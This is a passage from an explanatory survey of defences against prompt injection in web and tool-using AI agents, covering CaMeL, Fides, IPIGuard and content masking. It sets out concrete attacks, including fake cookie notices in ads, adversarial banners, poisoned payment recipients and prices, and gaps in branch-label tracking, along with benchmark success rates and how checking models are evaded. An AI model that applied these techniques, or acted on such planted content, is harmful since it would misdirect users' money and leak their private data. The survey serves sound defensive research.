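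Yes-or-no results are even more dangerous if the planner can see them. Fides normally hides every result from its planner, so the planner cannot branch at all. To make Fides work on screens, Foerster and colleagues let the planner read yes-or-no results before it wrote the next step. They acknowledge that a planner that kept asking about the same hidden text could eventually reconstruct all of it, so they set limits of 15 actions on the screen, 70 function calls in total, and 5 uses of any one hidden value. A CaMeL-style planner doesn't need these limits because it finishes planning before the first answer arrives.

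A reviewer can audit a finished plan for its worst branch without tracing 16.8 million paths. An average CaMeL-NOVA plan has 41 tool calls, and the reviewer could ask what would happen if the agent reached each one at the wrong moment. Combinations of calls are harder to check, because a path that both reads a private document and posts a message may be harmful even if each step is harmless alone.

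### A cookie notice inside an advertisement

Foerster and colleagues built two attacks on their own agent. In both, the attacker can only buy advertising space on a page the agent visits.

One attack exploits cookie notices. Where privacy law requires websites to ask about cookies, an agent must deal with the notice before doing anything else, so every plan includes code for this near the start. The attacker designs an advertisement that looks like a cookie notice. When the quarantined model identifies it as one, the interpreter enters the cookie branch. The interpreter then queries the model for the location of the accept button, and the model returns a point inside the advertisement. The interpreter clicks that point, which opens the attacker's site. The click was already in the plan, so the attack does not violate control-flow integrity.

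Used this way, the false notice triggers a branch of the plan and supplies a parameter, the coordinates of the click. Foerster and colleagues count both effects as branch steering.

With no further defence, the attack works whenever the plan handles cookies in roughly the standard way. Some plans instead search the page's code for a particular type of element, such as a button. This defeats a static advertisement, which contains only a picture and a link. The other common format, HTML5, lets advertisers supply their own code, which gives an attacker many more options.

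The attacker only needs to guess a step the plan is likely to include, such as closing a cookie notice or handling a login check or welcome screen. These steps are easy to guess, even though predicting the whole plan would be nearly impossible. When Foerster and colleagues generated three plans for each task, the plans used a similar mix of tools (a similarity score of 0.84 out of 1) but had almost no complete paths in common (0.04 out of 1).

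The attack has two variants. The multi-step variant avoids the checks that websites usually run on the links in advertisements they host, which would block a direct link to a malicious page. The false notice leads to a harmless intermediate site that does not check its advertisements, and a second false notice there leads to the attacker's page. This works if the task involves more than two pages, because the plan then handles cookies more than once. Each search for a cookie button applies to whatever is on the screen, and the planner had no way to tie it to a particular page. The delayed variant places the false notice on a page that the agent will reach later in its task, where the redirection is harder to notice.

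Once the agent lands on the attacker's site, the rest of the plan runs there. The attacker, who previously controlled one banner and perhaps one or two answers, now controls everything the quarantined model sees, and therefore every remaining branch that depends on the screen.

### An advertisement that alters the model's answer

The other attack uses an image that contains no readable message. The attacker starts with a blank banner and has a computer adjust its pixels until the quarantined model, when shown the page with the banner, gives the answer the attacker wants. The finished banner looks like random noise to a person. This attack requires access to the model's internals, which Foerster and colleagues had because anyone can download their quarantined model, UI-TARS-1.5-7B.

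In a test of the attack on the drugs.com task, the plan asked for the position of the link to the natural product database. The model instead returned the position of a link to one particular drug, explaining that this drug counts as a natural product. The agent clicked that link, which was a genuine link elsewhere on a genuine page and not the advertisement. A drug company could use the same trick to bring agents to its product. The test used one page, one model and a screenshot known in advance, so it shows that such an attack is possible but not how often it would work on live sites.

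How much harm either attack can do depends on what the user asked for. Foerster and colleagues go through an attacker's possible goals and what each would require:

| Attacker's goal | What the plan must contain | False answers needed |
|---|---|---|
| Bring the agent to the attacker's site | A routine step, such as closing a cookie notice | One |
| Make the user's task fail | Any step that has to find something on the screen | One |
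| Transfer money or submit a form | A step that does this, on a site where the user is logged in | At least two, consistent with each other |
| Send private data to the attacker | A step that reads the data and a later one that sends something | At least two |
| Perform an action that is not in the plan | Not applicable | Impossible |

They conclude that serious harm is harder to cause than nuisance. This is true across all tasks, but it is less reassuring for someone who uses an agent to pay bills, because every plan for that task contains a payment step and runs while the user is logged in. Zingrillo and colleagues later tested sensitive tasks like this, and 89.5% of attacks succeeded against the same basic design.

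### Checking the quarantined model's answers

Foerster and colleagues also tested two ways of catching false answers before the plan uses them. Both methods use another model, and if it flags a possible attack, they stop and show the user a record of the run.

The page-code check gives the other model the instruction, the proposed click, and a structured list of the page's elements taken from the page's code. The list can reveal what the screenshot does not, for example that a supposed login button belongs to an advertisement. The experiments used Claude Haiku 4.5 for this check. The second-model check adds GPT-5, which looks at the screenshot and the quarantined model's answer and judges whether they fit together.

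Each configuration faced the version of the cookie attack that it had a chance of stopping, in ten runs. It also ran on 17 ordinary tasks with no attack:

| | Page-code check | Page-code and second-model checks |
|---|---|---|
| Form of the false cookie notice | Static advertisement | HTML5 advertisement |
| Attack runs flagged | 6 of 10 | 5 of 10 |
| False alarms, Chrome tasks | 3 of 8 | 3 of 8 |
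| False alarms, other tasks | 1 of 9 | 0 of 9 |

The page-code check can stop the static advertisement because the standard code around such advertisements includes the word "Advertisement", and the model can detect that the proposed click falls inside that area. The check fails against HTML5 advertisements because the false cookie notice replaces the label in the list of elements.

GPT-5 can recognize from the screenshot that the notice sits inside an advertising banner, as a person easily could. But Foerster and colleagues had to write detailed instructions about such notices to make it act on this reliably, and when they tried to cover a wider range of attacks, the check stopped too many legitimate tasks. Nearly all the false alarms were genuine cookie notices that a checker flagged as fake. The exception was a spreadsheet cell that the page-code check mistook for a malicious overlay.

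The detection rates are hard to interpret. Six detections in ten runs is compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 26% to 88%. Foerster and colleagues attribute the failures to plans that handled cookies in an unusual way, so that the agent never found the false notice. Some runs without an alarm may therefore have contained nothing to flag, and the published counts do not separate these from real misses. If all four unflagged runs with the static advertisement contained nothing to flag, the page-code check worked every time it was needed. The false-alarm figures also need care because they cover up to five attempts at each task. On the first attempt at the Chrome tasks, the page-code check raised no false alarms and the combined checks raised two.

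Neither check caught the altered image, even when Foerster and colleagues made them so strict that false alarms became very frequent. One argument for using a different model is that an image optimised to deceive one model seldom deceives another, but the protection may be only partial. *ADVEDM* (2025), a study of altered images aimed at models that control robots, found that its attacks were less effective on commercial models from three other developers but still partly worked.

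The drugs.com attack did not need to transfer to another model. The banner only had to change the quarantined model's answer, because the new answer was still a real link with a plausible reason for choosing it. The checking model had no grounds to reject that link without evidence of a better one, which it might have found by searching the page itself without being shown the first answer. Foerster and colleagues were inspired by a similar method in conventional engineering, in which several independently written programs solve the same problem and a disagreement signals a fault. Their checkers, however, review an existing answer. Independent searches would probably expose more attacks of this type, but two models may also choose different links on a benign page, and every such disagreement would stop a legitimate task.

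The checks are also expensive. On the 17 test tasks, the bill for commercial models rose from $5.40 without them to $18.37 with both.

### Why Foerster and colleagues expect probabilistic defences

From these results, Foerster and colleagues conclude that defences for the data flow of screen-based agents will necessarily be probabilistic. Such a defence stops some attacks but is not guaranteed to stop any particular one.

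They argue that an agent has to let the page influence it, because it would be useless if nothing on the screen could affect which branch runs or where a click lands. A defence must therefore tell acceptable influence from malicious influence. A developer can write an exact rule for a named tool, such as one that forbids sending email to addresses outside the company, but not for `click`, whose effect depends on the page. The defence then has to rely on a model's judgement of a screen that the attacker can influence.

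The part about influence is hard to dispute, but the part about clicks depends on what information the defence has. Foerster and colleagues mention that planners could annotate each click with its purpose, or that websites could publish which actions they permit, but leave this as an open question. Their experiments also contain a small counterexample. A plan that accepted only buttons was immune to the static advertisement, because an ordinary program can check the page's code to see whether an element is a button. The conclusion is most convincing for a defence that sees only the screen and the proposed coordinates. Later in 2026, Zingrillo and colleagues, a group that includes Foerster, applied exact rules to the web request that a click sends rather than to the click itself.

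## How page content sets the values that actions use

In the headphone program, the planner had to leave the value of `item` open because it had no information about the shop's stock. Most errands leave a value open in this way because they involve looking something up. An attacker can exploit this by supplying a false value.

### Blanks in the plan

*IPIGuard* (An, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) makes these gaps explicit. It is for agents that use named tools. Before reading any outside data, a model draws up a graph of tool calls, with an arrow from each call to any call that needs its result. The model writes known parameter values into the graph and marks each of the others "unknown", along with the type of value that belongs there.

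In one of their examples, a user explains that Spotify raised its prices by 10% and asks the agent to send the company the difference for March. Simplified, the plan is:

```
1  history = get_most_recent_transactions()
2  send_money(recipient = <unknown: text>,
3             amount    = <unknown: number>,
4             subject   = "Price Adjustment for March Payment",
5             date      = "2024-05-15")
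```

The request doesn't include Spotify's account or the size of the March payment, so both have to come from the transaction history. Before the payment on line 2, a model reads the results so far and fills in the blanks. Its instructions are to match the declared types and change nothing else. The history shows a payment of $50, so the model enters the account that received it and an amount of 5.

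An and colleagues recognised that this step is open to attack when the attacker needs the same tool as the user. Suppose the history contains an order to send as much money as possible to another account. The plan already includes a payment with the recipient left blank, so the agent can obey without making a new call. As a countermeasure, IPIGuard lets the model write extra calls in response to instructions it finds, but never runs them. It returns a fake confirmation of the extra payment, and the model goes back to filling in the real one.

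In tests on AgentDojo with GPT-4o-mini, the most effective of four standard attack texts succeeded 27.19% of the time with no defence, 3.18% with the planned graph alone, and 0.32% with the graph and the fake calls.

All four attack texts contain instructions, but a line in the history saying that Spotify has changed its bank account does not. The fake call therefore has nothing to absorb, and the model may enter the new account on line 2. An and colleagues consider it less feasible to attack a tool that the user also needs, because attackers seldom know what the user will ask for. This reason is weaker on the web, where attackers can often infer the task from the page. For example, a seller can assume that an agent on a product page is deciding whether to buy.

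IPIGuard also does not strictly fix its plan, because the model may add read-only calls during the run. An and colleagues consider these calls safe, but even read-only calls can leak data.

### What attackers change

The most obvious value to target is the recipient of a payment or message. *SPA* describes a transfer that follows the user's intended steps but goes to a bank account the attacker chose, without any malicious instruction. *Right Tool, Wrong Parameters* (Wang, Ma and colleagues, 2026) calls this parameter poisoning. In its version, the correct account is in a payee record that the attacker cannot alter, but the agent takes the account number from the attacker's text instead.

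Attackers can also change an amount. In an example from *The Landscape of Prompt Injection Threats in LLM Agents* (2026), a user asks an agent to send a colleague half the cost of a team dinner, and the attacker adds a false "Correction" entry with a different total. The agent chooses the right tool and colleague but halves the false total, so checking its arithmetic would not reveal the problem. If the dinner cost $240 and the entry says $2,400, the colleague receives $1,200 instead of $120.

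An injection can also change the identifier of the item an action applies to. In an example from *PlanGuard* (2026), a user asks an agent to delete a temporary folder, and an injection makes it delete a system folder instead. An agent with a fixed plan is exposed to this only if it has to look up the folder's location instead of taking it from the user's request.

Finally, page content can set free text, such as the body of an email or comment. In the calendar example from Beurer-Kellner and colleagues, an injection could rewrite a message to the user's boss. Free text can also leak private data. In *Preventing Prompt Injection with Type-Directed Privilege Separation*, Jacob, Alghamdi and colleagues (2025) tested an agent that arranges meetings by email and can see the user's calendar. The other party replied asking for the week's calendar data, including all event descriptions. An unprotected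 agent running on GPT-4o leaked private details in 63 of 100 email threads.

That agent chose its replies as it went along, but an agent with a fixed plan could leak data in the same way. The plan would need one step that gives the quarantined model both the calendar and the other person's email, and another that sends whatever the model writes. The address would be correct, because the user asked the agent to write to this person.

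Security rules often restrict a message's recipient more strictly than its content. *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* describes a policy that accepts a recipient only from a trusted source but lets the message depend on untrusted content, such as a web search. This policy keeps messages from going to the wrong person, but strangers can still influence what the messages say. The paper's system, Fides, needs a separate rule to keep confidential data out of the message.

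### A $2,000 product at $199

Line 2 of the headphone program drops item C because the shop supplies its price, $2,000, as a number in a separate field. Suppose the shop's search returned only the sellers' descriptions. The planner would then have to ask the quarantined model for each price:

```
2a  for i in items:
2b      i.price = quarantined("What does this cost, in dollars?", i.description)
2c  cheap = [i for i in items if i.price < 200]
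```

C's seller opens the description with "Yours today for $199", but the shop still charges $2,000. The quarantined model returns 199. The interpreter confirms that this is a number, finds that it is less than 200, and keeps C. With a rating of 4.9, C now ranks above A. If C's reviews mention no defects, the agent buys it, and the user pays $2,000.

The description contains no instruction, and the comparison on line 2c works correctly. The purchase also doesn't include the false price, because `buy(item)` specifies only the item, not what the user expects to pay. Zingrillo and colleagues list this as an open problem for their own defence, which checks outgoing requests. If a checkout request contains only item identifiers, the defence has no total to compare with the budget.

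A careful shopper would notice the $2,000 total at checkout. The program could also catch it if the planner added a step that reads the total from the shop's own checkout field and stops if it is $200 or more. This works because the seller cannot write to that field.

Shops usually keep prices in a separate field, but they do this less consistently for other facts. Piet and colleagues give the example of memory cards whose capacity appears only in unstructured product data. They also cite a task from WebArena, a benchmark of web tasks, that asks for the cheapest dock with at least 11 slots. Listings give the number of slots in too many formats for ordinary code to handle. In such cases, the program may have no trusted field to check the seller's claim against.

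### What a type check can rule out

The interpreter can insist that the quarantined model's answer is a number, a yes or no, or an item from a fixed list. Let *T* be the set of permitted answers, *v* the answer that the interpreter receives, and *t* the true answer. A type check tests whether

*v* ∈ *T*,

whereas the user needs

*v* = *t*.

The plan needs a query only because the interpreter does not have *t*. If *T* has *n* members, including *t*, then *n* − 1 false values also pass the check. Narrowing the range may not help. For example, accepting only prices below $200 would exclude C's true price and let the attacker's through.

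A small *T* has security value. Jacob and colleagues let their quarantined model return only whole numbers, decimals, yes-or-no answers and choices from a fixed list. These values go to a second model, which chooses the agent's actions. No single value can express an instruction, but a long series of numbers could spell out a message letter by letter, so Jacob and colleagues also cap the length of lists.

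In a shopping agent with this defence, the quarantined model scored each review from 0 to 10 for how strongly it supported the product and for its relevance, and the agent used the median scores. The attacker put a fake safety alert in a review, claiming that the product was illegal and telling the agent to leave the page. Among products that the agent normally chose, the alert made an unprotected agent choose something else in 31.7% of cases, but it never did so when the agent used the scores. The agents completed about the same share of ordinary shopping tasks, 21.8% without the defence and 22.4% with it.

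The scores can still be wrong, and Jacob and colleagues acknowledge that their method does not prevent misinformation or deception. Suppose a product has five honest reviews with support scores of 7, 8, 9, 9 and 9. Adding one fake review with a score of 0 lowers the median only from 9 to 8.5, but adding six lowers it to 0.

In a fixed plan, the quarantined model's answer often goes straight into an action, so a value can do harm without expressing an instruction. For example, a bank account number is only a whole number, but if the plan uses the attacker's account number as the recipient of a payment, the attacker gets the money. The number of values permitted for a parameter can therefore matter more than their type.

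*Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* ranks types by how much information they can carry, with yes-or-no answers lowest, then choices from a list, then free text. Suppose a payment has to go to one of the user's 50 saved payees. An attacker who controls the choice cannot add a new account, but can still send the money to any of the 49 wrong payees, and the type check will accept it. If the recipient is free text, the money can go to any account. Short answers also limit leaks, because free text could reproduce an entire private document.

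### When one wrong answer is enough

In an example from Piet and colleagues, a user asks an agent to approve a pull request (a proposed change to a project's code) if the changes are valid. The plan has the quarantined model judge the code, which the attacker may have written. If the model wrongly answers "yes" once, the agent approves the change with the user's authority, which is all the attacker needs from the agent if the code contains a back door.

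Another of their examples is a task for a shop's administrator, "Delete negative reviews." The plan loops through the reviews and deletes those that the quarantined model classifies as negative. The damage one reviewer can do depends on how the planner writes the question. If the model reads each review separately, reviewers can affect only their own, perhaps by wording a complaint so that it passes as praise. If the model reads all the reviews in one call and returns a list of those to delete, one malicious review could get every other review deleted.

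Both versions have control-flow integrity, which is why Piet and colleagues describe the damage from such attacks as bounded. In the second version, though, the damage can still extend to all of the shop's reviews.

### STEER-Bench

Zingrillo and colleagues built STEER-Bench to measure how well agents resist attacks on their branches and parameters. Its 101 tasks include bank transfers, warehouse logistics and changes to drug doses, on pages with four different layouts. Some tasks appear in several configurations, for a total of 199 attacks in nine suites. Each suite targets one component of COBRA, the defence they propose in the same preprint.

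They also ran some of the attacks on two agents without COBRA. The reactive agent was UI-TARS-1.5-7B working alone. The fixed-plan agent was from *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (Foerster et al., 2026), with GPT-5 as the planner and UI-TARS-1.5-7B as the quarantined model. Foerster and colleagues left out the data policies that CaMeL and Fides include, and call their setup a worst case for this architecture.

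An attack counts as successful if the agent issues the targeted harmful action as a web request or tool call that breaks the limits for that point in the task. The attacker does not have to complete any larger scheme.

| Suite | What the attack does | Attacks in full benchmark | Fixed-plan agent | Reactive agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| S1 | Changes a field in an otherwise authorised request | 26 | 96% | 96% |
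| S2 | Redirects a valid action to an unauthorised site or address | 24 | 88% | 92% |
| S3 | Calls an unauthorised tool or gives it forbidden values | 15 | Not run | Not run |
| S4 | Moves an operation between a website and a tool interface | 72 | 89% | 100% |
| S5 | Supplies a required value only through untrusted content | 33 | 100% | 100% |
| S6 | Alters a site or tool description after the user approved it | 5 | Not run | Not run |
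| S7 | Tries to introduce an action outside the plan | 9 | 89% | 89% |
| S8 | Uses a permission left over from an earlier branch | 10 | 40% | 40% |
| S9 | Targets limits that should hold through four nested branches | 5 | 100% | 100% |
| All | | 199 | 89.5% | 94.4% |

S1 and S5 test false parameters most directly, and the fixed plan made no difference in either. The S5 suite tests whether an agent rejects a value from an untrusted source that it would accept from the user. An agent that keeps no record of sources cannot pass, so the 100% result for S5 is weak evidence of how easily false content deceives the model.

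The S7 result is surprising for an agent with control-flow integrity. It probably arose because STEER-Bench counts web requests, and a planned click on the wrong button can send an unplanned request. Zingrillo and colleagues also ran the fixed-plan agent on 51 injection attacks from OS-Harm, a safety benchmark for agents that operate computers, and the agent blocked them all.

Only 74 of the 199 attacks ran on the two baseline agents, because the rest require features they lack, such as tool calls. The overall success rates of 89.5% and 94.4% cannot be simple shares of those 74. For example, 66 successes would be 89.2% and 67 would be 90.5%. Zingrillo and colleagues presumably weighted each suite's rate by its size in the full benchmark, which gives both reported figures. With this weighting, S4 makes up 40% of each average. The gap between the two agents comes entirely from S2 and S4 and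 amounts to about four attacks in 74, which is too few to show that planning in advance helped.

UI-TARS-1.5-7B, the model that reads the screen for both agents, is small by current standards, with about 7 billion parameters (internal weights). The reactive agent has no other model. A stronger model might recognise some of the false content.

The benchmark also favours COBRA, which blocks all 199 attacks. Zingrillo and colleagues designed the suites to show what each component contributes, so the attacks break limits that COBRA can enforce. The false price in item C's listing might not count as an attack, because the request to buy C contains no price. The results are good evidence that a fixed plan alone does little to protect parameters when a small model reads the page, but they do not show how often such attacks would succeed on live websites.

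### A separate test with named tools

Wang and colleagues provide the closest thing to an independent check. Their benchmark, FactAuthBench, has 144 cases built on AgentDojo's banking, travel, messaging and office tools, so it involves no clicks. Each case pairs a normal run of a task with one where an attacker has planted false content. An attack succeeds if the attacker's value appears in a tool call that the agent executes.

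| | Attack success, Qwen3.6-27B | Attack success, GPT-4o | Tasks completed without an attack, Qwen3.6-27B | Tasks completed without an attack, GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 93.06% | 57.64% | 90.28% | 81.94% |
| IPIGuard | 47.92% | 67.36% | 70.83% | 81.94% |
| CaMeL with its policies | 0.69% | 2.08% | 43.75% | 39.58% |

An and colleagues measured an attack success rate of 1.75% for IPIGuard with GPT-4o, using AgentDojo's most effective standard injection. When Wang and colleagues tested it against false parameters, the rate was 67.36%, higher than with no defence. They propose a competing defence, so they have an interest in this result, but it fits IPIGuard's design. IPIGuard's planned graph blocks unplanned actions that change anything, and its fake calls absorb injected orders. Attacks with false parameters need neither unplanned actions nor orders. With Qwen3.6-27B, IPIGuard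 roughly halved the success rate, so its protection depends heavily on the model that fills in the missing values.

CaMeL also plans in advance, but it stopped nearly all of these attacks. Its interpreter records where each value came from and checks that record against a policy before it runs a tool. This protection also interfered with normal use, and CaMeL completed fewer than half of the tasks even with no attacker present.

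## Tracking where each value came from

CaMeL's interpreter records each value's origin in a provenance label, a tag that stays with the value and lists the sources that influenced it. Security researchers call this technique information-flow control, and Denning described its mathematics for ordinary programs in 1976.

When the agent reads data, trusted code attaches a label that names the source. When the plan computes a new value, the interpreter gives it the combined labels of all its inputs. Before an action runs, the interpreter checks the labels against a policy, a rule about which sources may influence that action. If the policy forbids the action, the interpreter stops or asks the user.

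### The rule for direct flow

Let *L*(*x*) be the set of sources that influenced a value *x*. If the plan computes *z* from the values *x*₁ to *x*ₙ, the rule for direct flow is

*L*(*z*) = *L*(*x*₁) ∪ … ∪ *L*(*x*ₙ).

If part of *z* comes from outside the plan, the interpreter adds that part's source to *z*'s labels. An answer from the quarantined model inherits the labels of everything the model read, because nobody can reliably tell which part of the text influenced the answer.

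The headphone program uses values from the user, the shop and the reviewers. If the policy for `buy` allowed only the user and the shop to influence a purchase, it would stop a plan from buying a product whose name came from a review.

The rule for direct flow does not catch the false defect report. A fake review leads the quarantined model to answer "yes" about item A, and the label on `defects` correctly includes the reviewers. But `defects` is not a parameter of `buy`. Line 7 uses `item`, which came from the shop's search results, so its label contains only the user and the shop. The policy allows the purchase, and the agent buys B.

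### The rule for branches

The reviewers influenced this purchase through line 6, which uses `defects` to decide whether line 7 runs. To record that influence, a value assigned inside a branch must also inherit the label of the branch's condition. If the assignment sits inside branches with conditions *c*₁ to *c*ₘ, the rule becomes

*L*(*z*) = *L*(*x*₁) ∪ … ∪ *L*(*x*ₙ) ∪ *L*(*c*₁) ∪ … ∪ *L*(*c*ₘ).

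An action inside a branch inherits the labels of the conditions in the same way. The two rules give these labels for the headphone program:

| Line | Value or action | Direct flow only | With the branch rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | `items` | User, shop | User, shop |
| 5 | `defects` | User, shop, reviewers | User, shop, reviewers |
| 7 | `buy(item)` | User, shop | User, shop, reviewers |

With the branch rule, the policy stops the purchase of B. It would also stop the purchase of A after honest reviews, because the label records that reviewers influenced the purchase but not whether they lied.

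### CaMeL's capabilities and its two modes

CaMeL's name comes from "capabilities for machine learning". A capability here is a record attached to a value, listing the value's sources and the people who may read it. According to *CaMeLoT* (2026), which builds on CaMeL, the policies are Python functions that the interpreter runs whenever the plan calls a tool.

Capabilities address the attack that Willison described, where an injection in the meeting notes replaces Bob's address with the attacker's. The quarantined model may still return the wrong address, but the document carries a list of its permitted readers. A policy for sending email can block the message because the attacker is not on that list. According to *PolicySniff* (2026), CaMeL can also ask the user to confirm a data flow that breaks its policy.

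CaMeL's interpreter accepts only part of Python to make tracking possible. *Tracking Capabilities for Safer Agents* (2026), which proposes a different system, points out that CaMeL's plans cannot define their own functions or use recursion.

In normal mode, CaMeL does not add the labels of conditions. *On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* (2026) models this mode with a plan that queries the quarantined model and sends an attacker 1 or 0, depending on the answer. The planner wrote both digits as constants, so either message passes the label check. But an injection can make the answer depend on the user's notes, and the digit then reveals something about the notes to the attacker. Strict mode adds the labels of conditions and is meant to close this channel. For the headphone program, normal mode would let the agent buy B, and strict mode would flag the purchase.

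Branch tracking in CaMeL still has a gap. *The LLMbda Calculus* found that the interpreter raises a variable's label only if the assignment inside the branch actually runs. The paper's example leaks a bank balance, but the same flaw affects purchases. Suppose the planner wrote the choice between A and B like this:

```
1  pick = B
2  if defects_A == "no":    # BRANCH
3      pick = A
4  buy(pick)                # ACTION; parameter: pick
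```

If A's reviews are honest, line 3 runs and `pick` inherits the reviewers' label, so the policy blocks the purchase of A. If a false report produces a "yes", line 3 does not run. `pick` then keeps its label from line 1, which does not include reviewers, so the interpreter lets the agent buy B.

The original headphone program has a similar weakness. The false report about A prevents the `break` on line 8 from running, which leads to the purchase of B. The branch rule flags that purchase only because the agent also consulted B's reviews.

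A sound version would raise the label of every variable that either side of a branch could change. This should be easier with a fixed plan, because a program can search both sides before the run. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (2026), which extends CaMeL to several cooperating agents, has the same flaw and leaves fixing it to future work.

*The LLMbda Calculus* found a second leak in the loop that restarts CaMeL's plans after a failure. Label tracking does not cover this loop. Whether the policy blocks an attempt can depend on a secret, so an attacker who gets the agent to keep retrying could extract the whole secret one bit at a time.

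*PolicySniff* reports that the CaMeL paper analyses leaks through conditional web requests, program errors and timing. Strict mode addresses the first two, and the timing example needs a clock, which the interpreter does not provide. *Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025) names three remaining gaps: CaMeL trusts the user's initial request, leaves side channels open, and does not prevent manipulated output. For example, CaMeL's labels can restrict where a false summary is sent, but they don't correct it.

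### Fides hides what the planner does not need

*Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* presents Fides, a system from Microsoft. Its planner picks one tool call at a time, so Fides relies on labels rather than a plan fixed in advance to keep attackers from adding actions.

Each value has an integrity label and a confidentiality label. The integrity label lists who could have written the value or, in the simpler version used for testing, marks it as trusted or untrusted. The confidentiality label lists who may read it. When Fides combines two values, it labels the result with everyone who could have written either value and only the people who may read both. Suppose Ana and Ben could have written one document and may read it, and the same is true of Ben and Carla for another. A summary of both documents would list all three people as possible writers but only Ben as a permitted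 reader.

Fides has two basic policies. The first allows a consequential action only if trusted data alone influenced the choice of tool and its parameters. The second lets a tool send data only to people who are allowed to read it. The second policy does not stop an injection from triggering a message, but it limits what the message can reveal.

If the planner read an untrusted email, its whole conversation would become untrusted and every later consequential action would break the first policy. Fides therefore replaces untrusted fields with variable names and leaves the trusted ones visible. To send a colleague a summary of three emails, the planner has the quarantined model write the summary into another variable, then passes that variable to the messaging tool. The tests used a looser version of the first policy that does not check parameters, so the message may contain untrusted text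 as long as that text did not influence the decision to send it.

Sometimes the next action depends on an email's content, such as whether it requests a meeting. The planner can then query the quarantined model for a yes-or-no answer and reveal only that answer. In a shopping agent, Fides's exemption for one-bit answers would let the false defect report through. Without it, revealing the answer would make the conversation untrusted, and the policy would block the purchase.

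For integrity, Fides applies a coarse branch rule, under which every choice the planner makes inherits the labels of everything the planner has seen. For confidentiality, Fides covers only direct flow. Someone who can see which tools the agent calls might infer a little about secret data, but the guarantee excludes such leaks, along with those through timing and the size of network messages. The paper argues that a stronger guarantee would be too restrictive, because an agent that had read anything secret could no longer use any tool that might write where outsiders can look.

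The paper also does not count an injection as successful if it only changes text. For example, an email could make the quarantined model return an empty summary without affecting the planner or leaking anything. Requiring trusted parameters would prevent this, but then the agent could not send summaries of untrusted email.

### Security and task completion on AgentDojo

Both systems' developers tested them on AgentDojo. *AgentDojo* (2024) introduced the benchmark with 97 user tasks and 629 security test cases. The agent uses named tools in four simulated settings: office work (email, calendar and files), banking, travel booking, and the workplace chat program Slack. Each security test pairs a user's task with an attacker's goal, such as sending calendar entries to an outside server.

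*Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* (2026) explains that the injections appear in realistic content, where a stranger could plausibly write, such as the body of an email. After each run, fixed checks inspect the simulated environment to see, for example, whether the agent transferred money. The paper counts over 900 pairs of tasks and attacks, presumably because the benchmark has grown.

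The Fides tests used GPT-4o and one of AgentDojo's stronger standard attacks. The comparison agent was a simple reactive one:

| | Successful attacks | Office tasks completed | Travel | Banking | Slack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple agent, no policies | 152 | 75.0% | 70.0% | 98.8% | 93.3% |
| Simple agent with policies | 0 | 37.0% | 73.0% | 37.5% | 20.0% |
| Fides, no policies | 21 | 63.5% | 50.0% | 65.0% | 63.8% |
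| Fides with policies | 0 | 59.0% | 41.0% | 52.5% | 47.6% |

The completion rates come from runs without an attack. With policies on, Fides did better than the simple agent in every area except travel, where the policies allow most of the necessary tools. Much of the remaining loss comes from tasks that require the planner to read untrusted data before choosing its next action. These make up about 44% of the banking tasks and 43% of the Slack tasks, but only 5% of the office tasks. A stronger planner also helps. With o1, a reasoning model from 2024, Fides completed 16% more tasks than the simple agent under the same policies, compared with 8% more with GPT-4o.

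The counts of successful attacks involve some judgement. AgentDojo's checks recorded three successful attacks against Fides with policies, but the researchers discounted them after inspecting the runs. For all agents, they discounted attacks whose tool call the policy had blocked, attacks that only changed text, and actions that the policy allowed, such as Slack messages without links. They also labelled as untrusted exactly the fields that at least one AgentDojo attack uses. This makes the comparison clean, but no website comes with a list of the fields that attacks will use.

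Turning on CaMeL's policies also halves the share of banking tasks it completes, according to *The LLMbda Calculus*. This fits the low completion rates that Wang and colleagues measured. The LLMbda paper also presents its own agent, Randori, which always enforces its labels. Randori completed about as many banking tasks as CaMeL did without policies, and resisted the attack in all but two of 1,296 attacked runs. The comparison covered only one of the four settings, but it suggests that enforcing labels does not have to reduce task completion as much as it does in CaMeL.

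### One page, many authors

AgentDojo's tools return data in separate fields, so a developer can give an email's sender and body different labels. A shop's web page arrives as one document that mixes the shop's buttons and prices with text from sellers, customers and advertisers. If the agent labels the page by its web address, the fake review counts as the shop's own text. If it gives the whole page the label of its least trusted author, the price and the buy button become untrusted too.

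Actions raise the same difficulty, because the effect of a click depends on the page. A defence has to examine the page to tell a purchase from a reply to a review, but the page also contains the attacker's text. Villa, Tan and colleagues (2026) call this the web entanglement problem in *Prismata*. They argue that CaMeL cannot be applied directly to the web because it relies on tools whose parameters have known meanings.

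A page's code offers some help because browsers turn it into a tree of nested elements, the Document Object Model (DOM), where reviews usually sit in their own container. Untrusted Content Masking and Prismata both use this tree to separate trusted from untrusted regions. Both use a reactive planner rather than fixing a plan in advance, but a fixed-plan agent could use their region labels as the starting point for tracking values.

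### Untrusted Content Masking

Before the planner sees a page, Untrusted Content Masking substitutes a placeholder, such as "review" or "advertisement", for every region that a stranger may have written. The planner can ask the quarantined model about the hidden content, but can only request a yes or no, a number, a date or a choice from a list. A stranger's text enters the planner's conversation only if the user approves it.

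*Untrusted Content Masking for Web Agents with Security Guarantees* assumes that an honest site owner marks the untrusted regions in the page's code. Marking these regions on GitLab, Booking.com and Reddit took 15 to 30 selectors (short rules that pick out elements of a page) per site. A region is untrusted if the site owner can't vouch for its content. A listing that a hotel supplies to Booking.com is therefore untrusted, even though it appears as part of the site.

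If the owner has not marked the page, a model can propose the selectors. It sees the page's structure with all the text removed, so a planted instruction cannot influence it. Compared with hand-made labels, the model's selectors missed none of the groups of untrusted elements on Reddit, 5.8% of them on Booking.com and 8.5% on GitLab. The guarantee holds only if every element is labelled correctly, and an attacker may need only one unmasked comment to reach the planner.

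In tests on ten purpose-built websites, masking did not reduce the share of tasks completed, but it multiplied the median cost of a task by 1.05 to 1.84. About 15% of tasks became cheaper, probably because the planner had less clutter to process. On GitLab, the agent could not answer questions that required text written by a stranger, such as which feature an issue requests, until the researchers let users approve text answers. In Chow and colleagues' own test on GitLab tasks, Untrusted Content Masking completed 75.3%, 17.6 percentage points fewer than their system, Baya.

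Masking keeps injected instructions away from the planner but does not label the quarantined model's answers with their sources. If the planner asks whether item A has defects and a fake review leads the model to answer "yes", nothing records that a reviewer influenced that answer. The paper calls the general problem selection hijacking, in which an attacker's content makes the agent pick the wrong candidate. It suggests querying all the candidates in parallel and treating several positive matches as a sign of tampering.

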